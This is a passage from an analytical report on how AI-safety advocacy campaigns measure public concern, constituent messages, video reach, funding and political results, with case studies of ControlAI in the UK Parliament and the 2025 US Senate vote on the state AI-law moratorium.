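A trial could settle more of the dispute by giving some legislators visits from constituents, others a visit from a lobbyist, others both and the rest neither, all on the same bill. If staff are right, constituents' visits should change more votes than the lobbyist's. Asking each office beforehand what it expects to find persuasive would also help, because honest answers should predict which kind of visit each office responds to.

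The obstacle is sample size, because researchers would need nearly 1,600 legislators in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points when about half of legislators support a bill. Four groups would take up most of the roughly 7,400 state legislators in the United States, so the researchers would have to combine many bills over several years. Vote counts also would not show whether a lobbyist got a clause removed before the bill reached the floor.

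All of these answers may also be out of date. The 19% who said in 2010 that personal emails had a lot of influence assumed that a person had made the effort to write them, and offices can no longer assume that.

### Concern, salience and action among the public

Pollsters can ask people whether AI worries them, whether it matters to them more than other issues, or whether they have done anything about it. Campaigns tend to quote answers to the first question. 80,000 Hours wrote in 2026 that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue isn't yet extremely important to them. It considers salience the main thing missing, since governments respond to voters' top priorities.

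The wording of a survey question can hide the difference between agreeing that an issue matters and voting on it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters, in which 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The word "alongside" let respondents agree without ranking AI above anything else, and the same people may well vote on the cost of living. To measure salience, a pollster has to make people choose, for example by asking which single issue will most affect their vote.

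In a 2016 survey that Fitch and colleagues cite, 48% of registered voters said they had contacted Congress in the past five years. A poll the same month found that only 11% of voters thought the average member listens to constituents. Many people therefore seem to contact Congress without much faith that it works, which doesn't fit well with the theory that people act because they believe their action will have an effect. They may do it because someone asked, or because they want to express a view.

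An older CMF survey supports the first explanation. *E-Mailing Congress for No Reason* (Mark, 2008) reports that 84% of surveyed internet users who had sent Congress a message had done so after a request from a third party such as an advocacy group. Some of these people would have written anyway, because groups mostly ask people on their own mailing lists, who are already active. The figure therefore doesn't show that requests cause most messages. Estimating the effect would also require the share of similar people who received a request and ignored it, and the share who wrote without receiving one.

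HispanicAd reported that people who had contacted Congress helped political campaigns with time or money at over twice the rate of others. This doesn't show that writing leads to giving. Writing may have drawn them into politics, or people who already care about politics may be more likely to do both.

A useful poll on AI would ask the same people whether AI worries them, where it ranks among their concerns, whether anyone has asked them to act on it, and whether they have contacted an official or given money because of it. If most worried people rank it low, a campaign needs to make it a higher priority for them. If many rank it high but have never been asked to act, the obvious next step is to ask them. People tend to overstate their civic activity, so campaigns should check reported contacts and donations against their own records where they can.

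### An hour at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a public talk at Harvard on the case that advanced AI could kill everyone. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35, then took questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after, and 89 of about 180 people completed both surveys.

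Before the event, the Harvard audience's median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, was already around 50%. The median was 5% in a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers a similar question without the condition about companies. After the event, the audience's average estimate had risen from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. The median rose to 70%, which exaggerates the change because people chose between broad bands and the median moved up by one band.

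Estimates changed most among the 15 people who had heard little about the subject. Nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten people who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them, but these numbers are too small to show much. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%.

The study had no control group, but little besides the talk is likely to have changed so many answers in an hour. A more serious concern is that people may have changed their answers without changing their beliefs. They had just heard a speaker argue for a high number, and the researchers acknowledge that some may have felt pressure to report one, even anonymously. Another 40 people completed only the first survey. If people who weren't persuaded were more likely to leave or lose interest, the results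 overstate the shift.

Neither survey asked whether people had written to a legislator or given money, or planned to. That would have been the more informative question for an audience in which 93% already agreed that the risk deserved priority. It would also have required a control group, since people could have acted in the following weeks for many other reasons.

The organisers could have run a small version of the missing test by showing a random half of the audience a link for writing to their representative on the final survey page. With 90 people in each half, they would have had a good chance of detecting an effect only if it was very large, such as a rise from 5% to 18% in the share who wrote. A speaker on a book tour could repeat the test at every stop and combine the results.

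## Campaign records: how many people acted or gave

Campaigns can measure action more directly than pollsters, because their contact tools record every message people send through them. Their records also cover viewers who were free to stop watching, unlike the paid participants in the experiments. But campaigns choose which figures to release, and they often publish the size of an audience or the number of actions without the information needed to work out what share of the audience acted.

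### Subscribers, viewers and senders

Andrea (2026), who works at ControlAI, reports that the organization collaborated on 14 videos between December 2024 and January 2026 with creators who have more than 20 million subscribers in total. Over the same period, by ControlAI's own count, more than 30,000 people in the United States and Britain used its tools to send lawmakers over 160,000 messages. *Write to your MP* showed about 150 users in April 2025, so the tools became much more popular within a year.

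Dividing the senders by the subscribers gives 0.15%, but this isn't a conversion rate because subscriptions overlap, many subscribers miss any given video, and YouTube also recommends videos to people who don't subscribe. A channel can also reach a large audience before it has many subscribers. The first video from AI in Context, a channel run by 80,000 Hours, came out in July 2025 and had over three million views by August, according to the organization's *Expression of interest* (2025).

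Views would be a better denominator, but Andrea doesn't give them. *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (Trazzi, 2025) mentions two videos that promoted ControlAI's tool, one with at most 80,000 views and one with 1.4 million. If all 14 videos had 80,000 views each, the total would be about 1.1 million, and 30,000 senders would be 2.7% of that. If each had 1.4 million, the rate would be 0.15%. Both rates assume that every sender came from one of the videos, but people can also reach the tools through ControlAI's emails or other groups' links.

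To calculate a response rate, ControlAI would need to know how many people watched each video, how many clicked its link and how many of those sent a message. The number of clicks would show where people give up. If few viewers click, the request isn't working. If many click but few send a message, the problem is probably the form.

The mailing list offers a firmer denominator, though for a different group of people. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza reports that ControlAI's list had over 200,000 subscribers in spring 2026, about a quarter of them in Britain, and that the British subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails. (lgonza belongs to Torchbearer Community, a group that ControlAI staff helped to found, so this isn't an independent count.) That is about one email for every five British subscribers. If nobody wrote twice, a fifth of them acted, but if each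 sender wrote five times, only 4% did. The subscribers had also already given ControlAI their address, and some may have done so while sending their first email. A fifth would be an impressive response from a mailing list, but it is weak evidence of how people respond when they have just seen a video.

The message total also looks smaller compared with all the contacts that congressional offices receive. If all 160,000 messages had gone to the 535 members of Congress, spread evenly over the 14 months, each office would have received about five a week. House offices typically estimated that they received 1,000 contacts of all kinds a week. An office could get many more campaign messages in the week after a popular video, when an aide would be most likely to notice them. If a campaign published its message counts by district and week, researchers could check for such surges.

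ControlAI's page about its American work gives a later total of over 195,000 messages to elected officials. ControlAI doesn't say how many people sent them, so the increase could come from new supporters or from the same ones writing again. We also can't calculate the increase by subtracting the earlier total, because that total included Britain.

### Minutes of attention per dollar

Creators know much more about how long people watch than about what they do afterwards. Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, used this to compare YouTube channels and podcasts about AI safety. They wanted a common unit of the kind that charity evaluators use in global health, and chose the quality-adjusted viewer-minute per dollar:

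$$M = \frac{V \times T \times w \times Q_a \times Q_f \times Q_m}{C}$$

Here $V$ is the number of views, $T$ the length of the video in minutes, $w$ the average share of it that people watch, and $C$ the cost in dollars. The three quality factors are personal judgments:

- $Q_a$ is the quality of the audience. It is 1 for a person chosen at random from the world's population, and higher for people with more influence or resources. An audience consisting only of the American president might score a billion.
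- $Q_f$ is the fidelity of the message, meaning how well the video conveys something important. A video scores 0.5 if a minute of it is worth half a minute of an average video by Robert Miles, a well-known presenter on AI safety.
- $Q_m$ is how closely the message matches what the evaluator wants people to hear, from −1 for the opposite to 1 for a perfect match.

Many creators supplied their own viewing data and costs. For others, Abramovitch and Chen estimated the costs and generally assumed that people watch a third of a video. They count unpaid work at the rate the creator would normally charge, and subtract income from advertising and sponsors.

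Trazzi, who also makes videos, posts short clips about AI on TikTok, and that channel shows how the calculation works. Trazzi reported 4.15 million minutes of viewing between 15 June and 10 September 2025. Abramovitch costed the 13 weeks at $2,000 each, or $26,000, which makes 160 viewer-minutes per dollar before any adjustment for quality. The adjustment then makes an enormous difference:

| Minutes per dollar | Combined quality score | Adjusted minutes per dollar |
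|---|---|---|
| 18, the first published estimate | 0.1, from Abramovitch and Chen | about 2 |
| 160, using Trazzi's viewing data | 0.1, from Abramovitch and Chen | 16 |
| 160, using Trazzi's viewing data | 1.0, from Trazzi | 160 |

Correcting the data raised the result for Trazzi's clips ninefold, and changing the judge raised it another tenfold. Abramovitch and Chen put good channels at about 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar, and paid promotion on YouTube at about 8 minutes per dollar before adjustment. Depending on the data and judge used, Trazzi's clips are either about as good as those channels or not far above paid promotion.

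The two also disagreed about the cost. Trazzi wanted to count only the four weeks that a grant had paid for, at a total of $8,000. Abramovitch replied that creators could then make themselves look cheaper by working unpaid for a while, although they would eventually need a salary. That seems right for a funder deciding whether to support a channel for years, but how much has already been spent is a separate question.

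Miles received an audience score of 12 and Rational Animations, a channel of animated explainers, received 4, largely because people named Miles first when Abramovitch asked about 50 of them which AI safety presenters they followed. Abramovitch sent the question to only four people who work in AI safety and asked the rest at a venue and a social event in San Francisco, but accepts that this may still have biased the answers. Scoring gifted computer science students highly makes sense if the goal is to recruit researchers. For a campaign that wants letters to Congress, a retired teacher in an undecided member's district may be more useful than a gifted student in another country.

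Michael Dickens, who commented on the article, objected that a viewer's first minute probably matters far more than the hundredth. He ranked the channels by views per dollar instead, which put Trazzi's clips first with 217, six times as many as AI in Context. Abramovitch asked in reply when anyone had last acted because of a video lasting under a minute. Drew Spartz, another creator, said that advertisers pay much more for long videos than short ones. Advertisers have good reason to know what makes people buy things, so their prices are useful indirect evidence that longer videos influence behaviour more. It is less certain that longer videos are also better at getting people to write to a legislator.

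*The Creator Fellowship*, from the venue Mox, proposed paying 20 fellows to spend three months making videos about AI safety. To argue for funding, it cited a return of about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar. That is a lot of attention for the money, but a funder who wants people to contact their representatives would still need to know how many viewers do so.

### Two videos with the same tool

Trazzi's main criticism of the measure starts from a reply to a comment, in which Abramovitch wrote that a funder is really trying to buy thought, career changes, protests or letters to government. Trazzi argues that, if so, someone should count those.

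On 30 May 2025, Siliconversations, then a fairly unknown YouTube channel, released a video showing viewers that they could email their representatives with ControlAI's tool in 17 seconds. The video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least 2.5 emails per 100 views. A collaboration between ControlAI and Rational Animations had about 18 times as many views, but Trazzi believes, from talking to both organisations, that it led to far fewer emails. If it led to no more than 2,000, the rate was at most 0.14 emails per 100 views.

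Trazzi thinks Siliconversations did better because the request was the whole point of the video. Repeatedly asking viewers to send an email may well work better than talking about AI in general and leaving a link. But the channels have different audiences, and fans of a small channel may be more willing to do what its presenter asks. YouTube also showed the larger video to far more people, many of whom were probably less interested in the subject. The comparison would be much stronger if one channel released both kinds of video, or showed each to half its audience.

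It also counts emails rather than the people who sent them. ControlAI's users contacted five offices each on average. If these senders did the same, the 2,000 emails would have come from about 400 people, or 0.5% of views. That would still be a good result for an online video, but it is a fifth of the rate implied by the headline figure.

Even if Trazzi is right about the emails, the larger video may have done more good. Suppose a form email is worth a quarter as much as a personal letter, so that 2,000 of them are worth 500 letters. The larger video reached about 1.3 million more people. Even if it produced no emails, it would still have done more good as long as reaching 2,600 viewers is worth more than one letter. That could be true if a few of those viewers bring it up with friends or vote differently, but not if they all forget it by the next day. We can't tell from the number of emails,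 because it leaves out everyone who watched and did nothing that a tool could record.

Trazzi proposes replacing viewing time with views and adding three factors:

$$S = V \times Q_a \times Q_f \times Q_m \times s \times Q_n \times Q_o$$

The factor $s$ is the number of successful responses to the call to action per view. $Q_n$ is higher for neglected kinds of video that the field most needs, and $Q_o$ is higher for original ideas than for retellings of familiar ones. Since $V \times s$ is the number of times people acted, the formula weights that count by five judgments, and a video that asks for nothing scores zero however many people it informs.

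This makes the formula useful for comparing two requests, but not for deciding whether to make one. Trazzi acknowledges part of the problem, which is that a video may be the first step in a career change that takes years. Chen had distinguished three jobs a video can do: introduce people to a topic, convince them to act, or inform people who already work in the field. Trazzi would therefore compare channels mainly with others that do the same job. This avoids the worst of these distortions, but a funder must still decide how to divide money between the jobs.

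Some reported "conversion rates" count people who changed their minds rather than people who acted. In a comment on Abramovitch and Chen's article, the founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which informs the public about existential risk, said that 22% of people had lastingly changed their minds about AI after exposure to its media work. The founder multiplied rates like this by the estimated audience to get about 1.8 million people, but noted that the audience figures, mostly based on circulation, may be too high. Many of those people may take AI more seriously, but the calculation doesn't measure whether any of them wrote a letter.

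### AI in Context and the request at the end

The team behind AI in Context says it knows little about what viewers do after watching. Its first video, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, dramatises AI 2027, a scenario in which AI advances very fast. By late December 2025 it had 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours of viewing, according to the team. The video cost about $160,000 including staff time, or about 11 cents per hour of viewing.

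The video ends with a section on what to do, which directs viewers to links in the description. Trazzi notes that these include 80,000 Hours and ControlAI. This is a kind of request, but viewers have to choose among several unrelated steps before starting.

Many viewers probably never heard the request. The average view lasted 29% of the video, so at most 29% of views, or about 2.6 million of 8.9 million, can have covered all of it. The actual number is almost certainly lower, because partial views also count toward the average. A few viewers may have skipped ahead to the ending. Placing the request last protects the warning, but it also means that the response rate is best calculated from the number of views that reached the request, which is much smaller than the total. Siliconversations avoided this problem by talking about the email throughout.

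The team reports views, hours watched, likes, comments and subscriptions, but not clicks on those links or any sign-ups that followed. About 197,000 people subscribed to the channel, one for every 45 views. Subscribing is a response that lets the team reach these people again, but it doesn't commit them to anything. The team wants viewers to act on what they learn but hasn't decided what they should do. It says it lacks good data on who is watching or whether watching changes behaviour, and calls measuring its impact its biggest open question.

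Its estimate of the value of viewing is correspondingly vague. An hour of watching might be worth between 1/300 and 1/3 as much as an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. Readers are more likely to be people the charity wants to advise, but viewers are less likely to have found the charity any other way. Even a team with this much viewing data can't narrow the range below a factor of 100, so outsiders should also be cautious about comparing channels by the minute.

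A second video, about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself MechaHitler, had only 2.7 million views, but its viewers watched a larger share of it (35% on average) and were more likely to press the like button. The first video still had more total hours of viewing. To know which video a campaign should copy, the team would need to count what viewers did afterward.

The next video could recommend one step, with its own link, so that the team could count how many people take it. The team could also show some viewers a version that repeats the link partway through. Recommending only one step would be less flexible, since an interested student and a worried parent might want to do different things, but the team could compare the count with the following video's.

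### The mass campaigns of 2026

In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute launched Protect What's Human, an $8 million American advertising campaign. One 60-second advertisement is about whether children will still grow up with the friends, teachers and first dates that shaped their parents, and includes the words "we should have a say" about the future of AI. Another is about the hands that built America and ends with the words "Protect what's human, regulate AI."

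That slogan describes what the government should do and gives viewers no action to take. The campaign's website does include a call to action, but television viewers have to find the site themselves. The advertisements are therefore closer to awareness-only content than an $8 million "campaign for regulation" suggests, although they could make people more receptive to a request, from a friend or by email, to write to a legislator.

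The budget gives a rough idea of the possible reach but doesn't show how many people actually watched. Abramovitch and Chen estimate that both YouTube promotion and a Super Bowl advertisement buy about 8 viewer-minutes per dollar. At that rate, if the institute spent the whole $8 million on airtime, Americans would have watched about 64 million minutes, or 64 million complete viewings of a one-minute advertisement. Production costs would reduce that total, and the number of people reached would be smaller still because many would see the advertisement several times.

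The response to these advertisements would be easier to measure than the response to a YouTube video, because advertisers can choose where to advertise. The institute could run the advertisements in randomly chosen cities and compare website visits, messages to legislators and donations between those cities and others. It could also give half the chosen cities a version that ends with a web address and a specific request. The difference in response between the two halves would be close to the effect of asking.

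Team Human's creators made a more direct appeal by asking their followers to sign a statement. The Center for AI Safety announced the campaign on 8 October 2026, five days after its launch. It reported that the creators had 300 million combined subscriptions but did not report how many people had signed.

A total taken that early would have been of little use anyway. Signatures usually arrive quickly after a video and then tail off, and some viewers watch weeks later. The most useful figure would be signatures per view for each creator, which the campaign can record if every creator uses a different link. If channels that rarely mention AI get nearly as many signatures per view as those that cover it all the time, mass appeals have a lot of room to grow. If they get hardly any, the 300 million is mostly an audience that won't respond to this request.

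That autumn, the Center for AI Safety also asked musicians to write original songs about life with AI and offered $25,000 in prizes. Writing a song takes far more effort than giving a signature and might persuade other people, but the prize money makes it hard to infer how many entrants cared about the cause.

A campaign's total views and total actions don't show what share of viewers acted. For example, RepresentUs' *2025* reports nearly 60 million views of the American anti-corruption group's content and over 700,000 actions that year, or about one action per 85 views. That ratio isn't a conversion rate, because the group credits the actions to its volunteer network, and a committed volunteer who never watched a video could have taken dozens of them. The same problem would arise if Team Human divided its signatures by its subscriptions, or if ControlAI divided its messages by its views.

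### Who pays for the videos

Large funders, rather than viewers, often pay for AI safety videos. Rational Animations told Abramovitch and Chen that it has received about $4.4 million in grants. They had already traced $2.8 million to Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, and $400,000 to the FTX Future Fund, so those two supplied at least 72% of the total. Robert Miles had received about $300,000 over three years from the Long-Term Future Fund, another grantmaker. 80,000 Hours paid for AI in Context, and the Future of Life Institute funded Protect What's Human.

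We can't tell from these cases how much small donors give to AI safety groups overall, but replacing the grants to Rational Animations would take about 37,000 people giving $10 a month for a year. That is more people than had used ControlAI's tools by January 2026, even though sending an email is free. A group that relies on a few grantmakers can keep going without small donations, but it is vulnerable if one of those grantmakers changes its priorities.

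None of the ControlAI results that Andrea highlights is a sum of money. The account ends with an appeal for funds that invites donors and partners to email the organisation, which suits someone considering a large gift better than someone with $20 to spare. It may make sense to ask everyone to write to legislators but only a few people to donate, because a large donor is worth a conversation and a request for small donations would distract viewers from the request to write.

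Creators can also raise money from sponsors, which doesn't require viewers to give anything. In the discussion of Abramovitch and Chen's article, one creator estimated that a sponsor would pay $30,000 to $70,000 for a long video with a million views. To raise $50,000 from viewers, a creator would need 1,000 gifts of $50, or one donor for every thousand views. A sponsor is probably the safer choice, and its payment is more likely to be new money for AI safety than a gift from someone who already supports several groups. Abramovitch and Chen estimated that Cognitive Revolution, a podcast about AI, had brought in about $500,000 over two years, mostly from sponsors and advertising, against costs of $750,000.

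A group that wants to know whether its videos raise money can give each video its own donation link and compare gifts in the following weeks with those in an ordinary week. It should ask new donors whether they had been planning to give anyway and which other causes they support. For recurring gifts, it also needs to know how many donors are still giving a year later, since an enthusiastic viewer may cancel after the first payment.

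Links will miss some of the most valuable responses. Three people told Abramovitch that they work in AI safety because of Robert Miles' videos. Such a viewer might watch for years before changing jobs or making a large donation, and by then have no reason to use the link under any one video. A group can find some of these people by asking donors and staff where they first heard about AI risk, but people remember a favourite presenter more easily than the newsletter or friend that finally got them to act.

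## Case reports: four campaigns aimed at a political result

Contact tools don't record what happens after a message is sent, but four recent campaigns also had a political result to check: signatures from British parliamentarians, a Senate vote on state AI laws, a bill to ban superintelligence and a primary election in New York. None of the campaigns had a control group, and each result had several plausible causes besides the campaign's appeals.

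### ControlAI in the British Parliament

In December 2024 ControlAI began writing to parliamentarians it had no connection with. It offered each a briefing on AI risk and then asked them to sign its statement. By 5 May 2026 it had 125 signatories, according to lgonza. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. About three staff did this work.

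The statement is milder than ControlAI's goal of prohibiting superintelligence. Signatories warn that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and ask the UK to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation" of the most powerful AI. lgonza rates this as a demanding request, and signing does attach a politician's name to a warning about extinction. But a Labour MP who signs is only asking a Labour government to keep its promise, which is much safer than voting against the government.

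In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes the briefings she gave as one of ControlAI's advisors. Most politicians she met knew AI only from occasional use of a chatbot. She would show them the 2023 statement on extinction risk and its list of signatories, because the claim that AI might kill everyone is more credible from a Nobel laureate than from a stranger. She also brought press articles and a poll in which 87% of Britons supported making developers prove that their systems are safe before release. At the end she asked for support, and tried to remember to ask which colleague she should see next. Because parliamentarians are too polite to call a meeting a waste of time, she judged success by what they did afterwards.

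About a third of the lawmakers she had briefed by mid-May 2025 signed. A year later ControlAI's reported conversion rate was 48.5%, from at least 160 meetings. Those two numbers don't produce 125 signatures:

$$160 \times 0.485 \approx 78$$

At that rate ControlAI would have needed about 258 meetings to reach 125 signatures. It needed fewer because some politicians signed without a briefing, either by email or in person before the meeting started, and the rate leaves them out. On these figures, about 47 politicians did so, more than a third of the total. lgonza credits constituents' emails alone with 5 to 10 signatures, which leaves around 40 people who signed for some other reason, perhaps because ControlAI asked them in writing or a colleague recommended it. The estimate of 47 would be lower if ControlAI held many more than 160 meetings, and higher if some meetings were with people who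 had already signed.

The share of briefed lawmakers who signed also seems to have risen steeply. If a third of the first 70 signed, or about 23 people, the next 90 meetings must have produced about 55 signatures, a rate of 61%. Better pitches or a growing list of colleagues who had already signed could explain the rise. Some lawmakers briefed early may have signed months later, and the two rates may be defined differently. Constituents' emails could also have contributed, since ControlAI's British mailing grew mainly in the second half of 2025 and more MPs were hearing about AI from voters when the later meetings took place.

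ControlAI's success is compatible with the lobbying experiments by Camp and colleagues, in which briefings had no detectable effect, because the outcomes differ. Legislators could co-sponsor a veterans' bill without ever meeting the lobbyist, and 16% of the control group did. Almost nobody would sign ControlAI's statement without being approached, so there is little doubt that ControlAI caused nearly all 125 signatures. It is unclear whether signing changes anything else the signatory does.

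### What the 10,000 emails added

If the 10,000 or so emails from ControlAI's British subscribers produced 5 to 10 signatures, each signature took roughly 1,000 to 2,000 emails.

The 1,000 or more emails per signature were spread across many MPs. Divided evenly among the 650 members of the Commons, 10,000 emails are about 15 each. Five to ten signatures are about 0.8% to 1.5% of MPs, so by this estimate 15 emails raised an MP's chance of signing by around one percentage point. That is far below the 20 points in Bergan's New Hampshire trial, where the districts were tiny and the bill was about to reach a vote.

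The estimate of 5 to 10 could be too low or too high. It seems to count only politicians who signed because of emails alone. An MP who ignored ControlAI's invitation until 20 constituents wrote, then accepted a briefing and signed, would count as a success for the briefing. But an MP who signed after a constituent's email might also have signed if ControlAI had sent the email itself.

ControlAI could test fairly easily whether emails from constituents lead MPs to sign. Its mailing list averages about 77 subscribers per British constituency. It could take the 600 or so MPs who haven't signed, ask subscribers in a random half of their constituencies to write to them, and then invite all 600 to a briefing. With 300 MPs in each half, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in signing from 7% to 14%, but it would miss a rise of one percentage point. It could also show whether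 the emails got ControlAI more meetings, which is more likely than a rise in signing, given Wiener's results on meeting requests.

### Faster than other campaigns?

lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concludes that it is among the fastest and most efficient. The comparison has a conflict of interest, which its authors state openly. Besides their ties to ControlAI through Torchbearer Community, they gave ControlAI the chance to comment on the draft. The authors also chose the comparators. All eight are well known and fairly successful, which makes the test harder for ControlAI, but they differ so much that the result depends on what one counts.

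The closest match is Zero Hour, a small group that has asked parliamentarians since 2020 to back its Climate and Nature Bill. It has 246 supporters in Parliament after about five and a half years, or roughly 45 a year. ControlAI's 125 in 16 months works out to about 94 a year, twice as fast. But ControlAI's total includes 32 members of devolved legislatures and about 46 peers, who have no constituents and never face an election. Counting only MPs gives a different picture:

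| Campaign | MPs who signed | Duration in months | MPs per month | What they put their name to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | about 46 | 16 | 2.9 | A statement asking for binding regulation |
| Zero Hour | 192 | about 66 | 2.9 | A named bill |
| People's Pledge | 87 | about 12 | 7.3 | A referendum on EU membership |
| Big Ask | 412 | 42 | 9.8 | A motion with no legal force |

On this measure, ControlAI is level with Zero Hour and well behind the other two. lgonza's claim that ControlAI reached about 8.9% of all parliamentarians has a similar problem. The percentage implies a total of about 1,400, roughly the size of the Commons and Lords without the devolved legislatures. The 93 Westminster signatories would be 6.6% of that total.

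ControlAI started from a worse position than Zero Hour or the People's Pledge. Parliament had already declared a climate emergency before Zero Hour began, and 61% of the public supported an EU referendum before the People's Pledge launched. When ControlAI started, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI. ControlAI still matched Zero Hour's pace, which is impressive. But new campaigns may collect their easiest supporters first, so ControlAI's first 16 months aren't a good guide to its next 50.

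The Big Ask is the most relevant comparison for calls to action because it relied on them. Friends of the Earth launched the campaign in 2005, with the singer Thom Yorke, to win a law requiring the government to cut emissions. Around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 64% of MPs signed a motion. A Climate Change Bill appeared in the Queen's Speech 18 months after the launch and became law in November 2008.

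That is about 485 letters per signature, but the figure isn't directly comparable with ControlAI's 1,000 to 2,000, because the 412 MPs include those who would have signed anyway, while lgonza's 5 to 10 are only those credited to emails. Dividing ControlAI's 10,000 emails by all 46 of its MPs gives 217 per signature, fewer than the Big Ask's 485. Because both of these ratios count every MP who signed, neither measures the effect of a letter.

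The Big Ask also had more than 100 organisations in its coalition and 120 to 150 staff at Friends of the Earth. The letters may have mattered because they arrived when the Conservatives under David Cameron were competing with Labour to look good on the environment. Even so, the campaign is the best precedent for a mass appeal that ended in a new kind of law. To repeat it, an AI campaign would need about 20 times as many messages as ControlAI's British subscribers have sent, and probably a bill for those messages to support.

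Other cases on lgonza's list are less encouraging. Greenpeace's Project Climate Vote collected 223,737 pledges from voters but produced only 10,315 emails to candidates, about one for every 22 pledges. The Conservative Environment Network shrank from more than 130 MPs at its peak to 49 after the 2024 election. Some of ControlAI's 32 devolved signatories may also have lost their seats, because Scotland and Wales held elections two days after its count. Zero Hour's bill had far more MPs behind it than ControlAI has, but when it came up for debate in January 2025, the Commons voted to adjourn the debate and the bill didn't pass.

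### Amendment NC12

ControlAI thinks of its work as a funnel, in which a briefing leads to a signature, then a public statement, then action in Parliament. This work has led to two debates in the House of Lords and to NC12, an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI helped to draft the amendment, and Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and ControlAI supporter, tabled it on 18 March 2026.

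The amendment would let the Secretary of State order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or human life on a large scale. The Secretary of State would also have to report on what might cause such an emergency, including the development of superintelligence. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it.

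The House had not yet considered NC12 when lgonza wrote in May, so its known results are the tabling itself and some national press coverage. Backbench amendments seldom pass against a government's wishes, and MPs often withdraw them once a minister has replied. Even if all 11 co-sponsors had signed ControlAI's statement, they would be only about a quarter of the MPs who did, and an MP risks little by co-sponsoring compared with rebelling in a vote. We would expect so few co-sponsors if many signatories were sincere but not very committed.

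A recorded vote on NC12 or a similar measure would be the best available test of whether signatures predict votes. If signatories voted for it much more often than other MPs from the same party with similar records, that would suggest they do. Even then, the signatories might simply have been MPs who already cared about the issue. To test whether its briefings changed votes, ControlAI would need to approach MPs in a random order and compare the votes of MPs it had briefed by the day of the vote with those of MPs it hadn't reached.

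It is also unclear whether ControlAI is persuading the right people. British governments control most legislation, and lgonza counts at least 530 meetings between ministers and AI companies or their allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. Ministers are supposed to meet industry, so this isn't evidence of impropriety. But if ministers make the decision, 46 MPs matter mainly because they can make trouble for the government, and emails from constituents give them a reason to do so.

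### The vote on state AI laws

The American fight over state AI laws produced a much larger result than anything in Britain. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state and local AI laws. AI safety supporters circulated requests to stop it in the Senate. A typical request asked people to spend five minutes calling and emailing their two senators, then at least ten minutes contacting members of the Budget Committee, then five contacting the party leaders, and to call again every day. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

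Senators don't publish their call logs, so the number of calls is unknown. The calls aren't needed to explain most of the 99 votes to remove the moratorium. Republicans held 53 seats, so if all 47 Democrats and independents opposed the moratorium, its opponents needed four Republicans. Once they clearly had four, the other Republicans had no reason to go on record supporting an unpopular measure that was going to lose. Even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it. Explaining the result therefore requires knowing what moved the first few Republicans.

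Many other people were trying to persuade them. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors wrote to Congress opposing the moratorium. Child-safety groups feared losing laws that protect children from chatbots and deepfakes, while musicians and actors feared losing laws against AI copies of their voices and faces. The performers' concern was especially important to Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, which has a powerful music industry and had passed such a law in 2024.

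The last-minute negotiations suggest that artists and child-safety groups had more influence than people worried about extinction. Two days before the vote, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a compromise that would shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt laws on children's online safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses. People who draft a compromise usually aim it at the opponents they most need to win over, and these exemptions addressed the concerns of artists and some child-safety groups but did not address extinction risk. The compromise collapsed within about a day because these groups thought the exemptions too weak, and Blackburn led the amendment that removed the whole provision.

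The sample script asked senators to raise a point of order because the moratorium broke a Senate rule against putting non-budget items in this kind of bill. The moratorium's supporters had foreseen this objection. Cruz tied the provision to federal broadband money, and the Senate's parliamentarian let it stand. Opponents won in a different way, so the script's main argument probably didn't defeat the moratorium. The calls may still have helped, since an aide would log "oppose the AI moratorium" whatever the caller said about procedure.

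Some of the calls were also probably wasted. The campaign encouraged people to contact Budget Committee members from other states, but offices mostly count messages from their own constituents. Calls to Democrats could do little except confirm a position they already held. The useful calls came from undecided Republicans' home states, and these were probably a small share of the total.

The strongest case for the callers is that they drew attention to the moratorium. It was a short passage in a very long bill, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman, admitted that she had voted for the bill without knowing the moratorium was in it. AI safety groups follow AI legislation closely, and early calls may have alerted offices, journalists and other groups to something they would otherwise have noticed too late. If so, the calls contributed by helping to bring in the governors and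 artists, and the two explanations are compatible. Bergan would also expect a few messages to matter most on an obscure passage in a budget bill.

Dates would help separate these explanations. Researchers could ask the offices of the first Republican opponents for their weekly mail reports, then compare when calls surged with when each senator came out against the moratorium and when the governors and attorneys general wrote. If a senator turned against it after a surge of local calls but before the governors' letter, that would be evidence that the calls had an influence. Interviews with staff would also help.

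Supporters of the moratorium tried again that autumn, when Republican leaders considered adding a similar provision to the annual defence bill. The leaders dropped it in December. President Trump then signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so those laws remained at risk even though the moratorium's opponents had won twice in Congress.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

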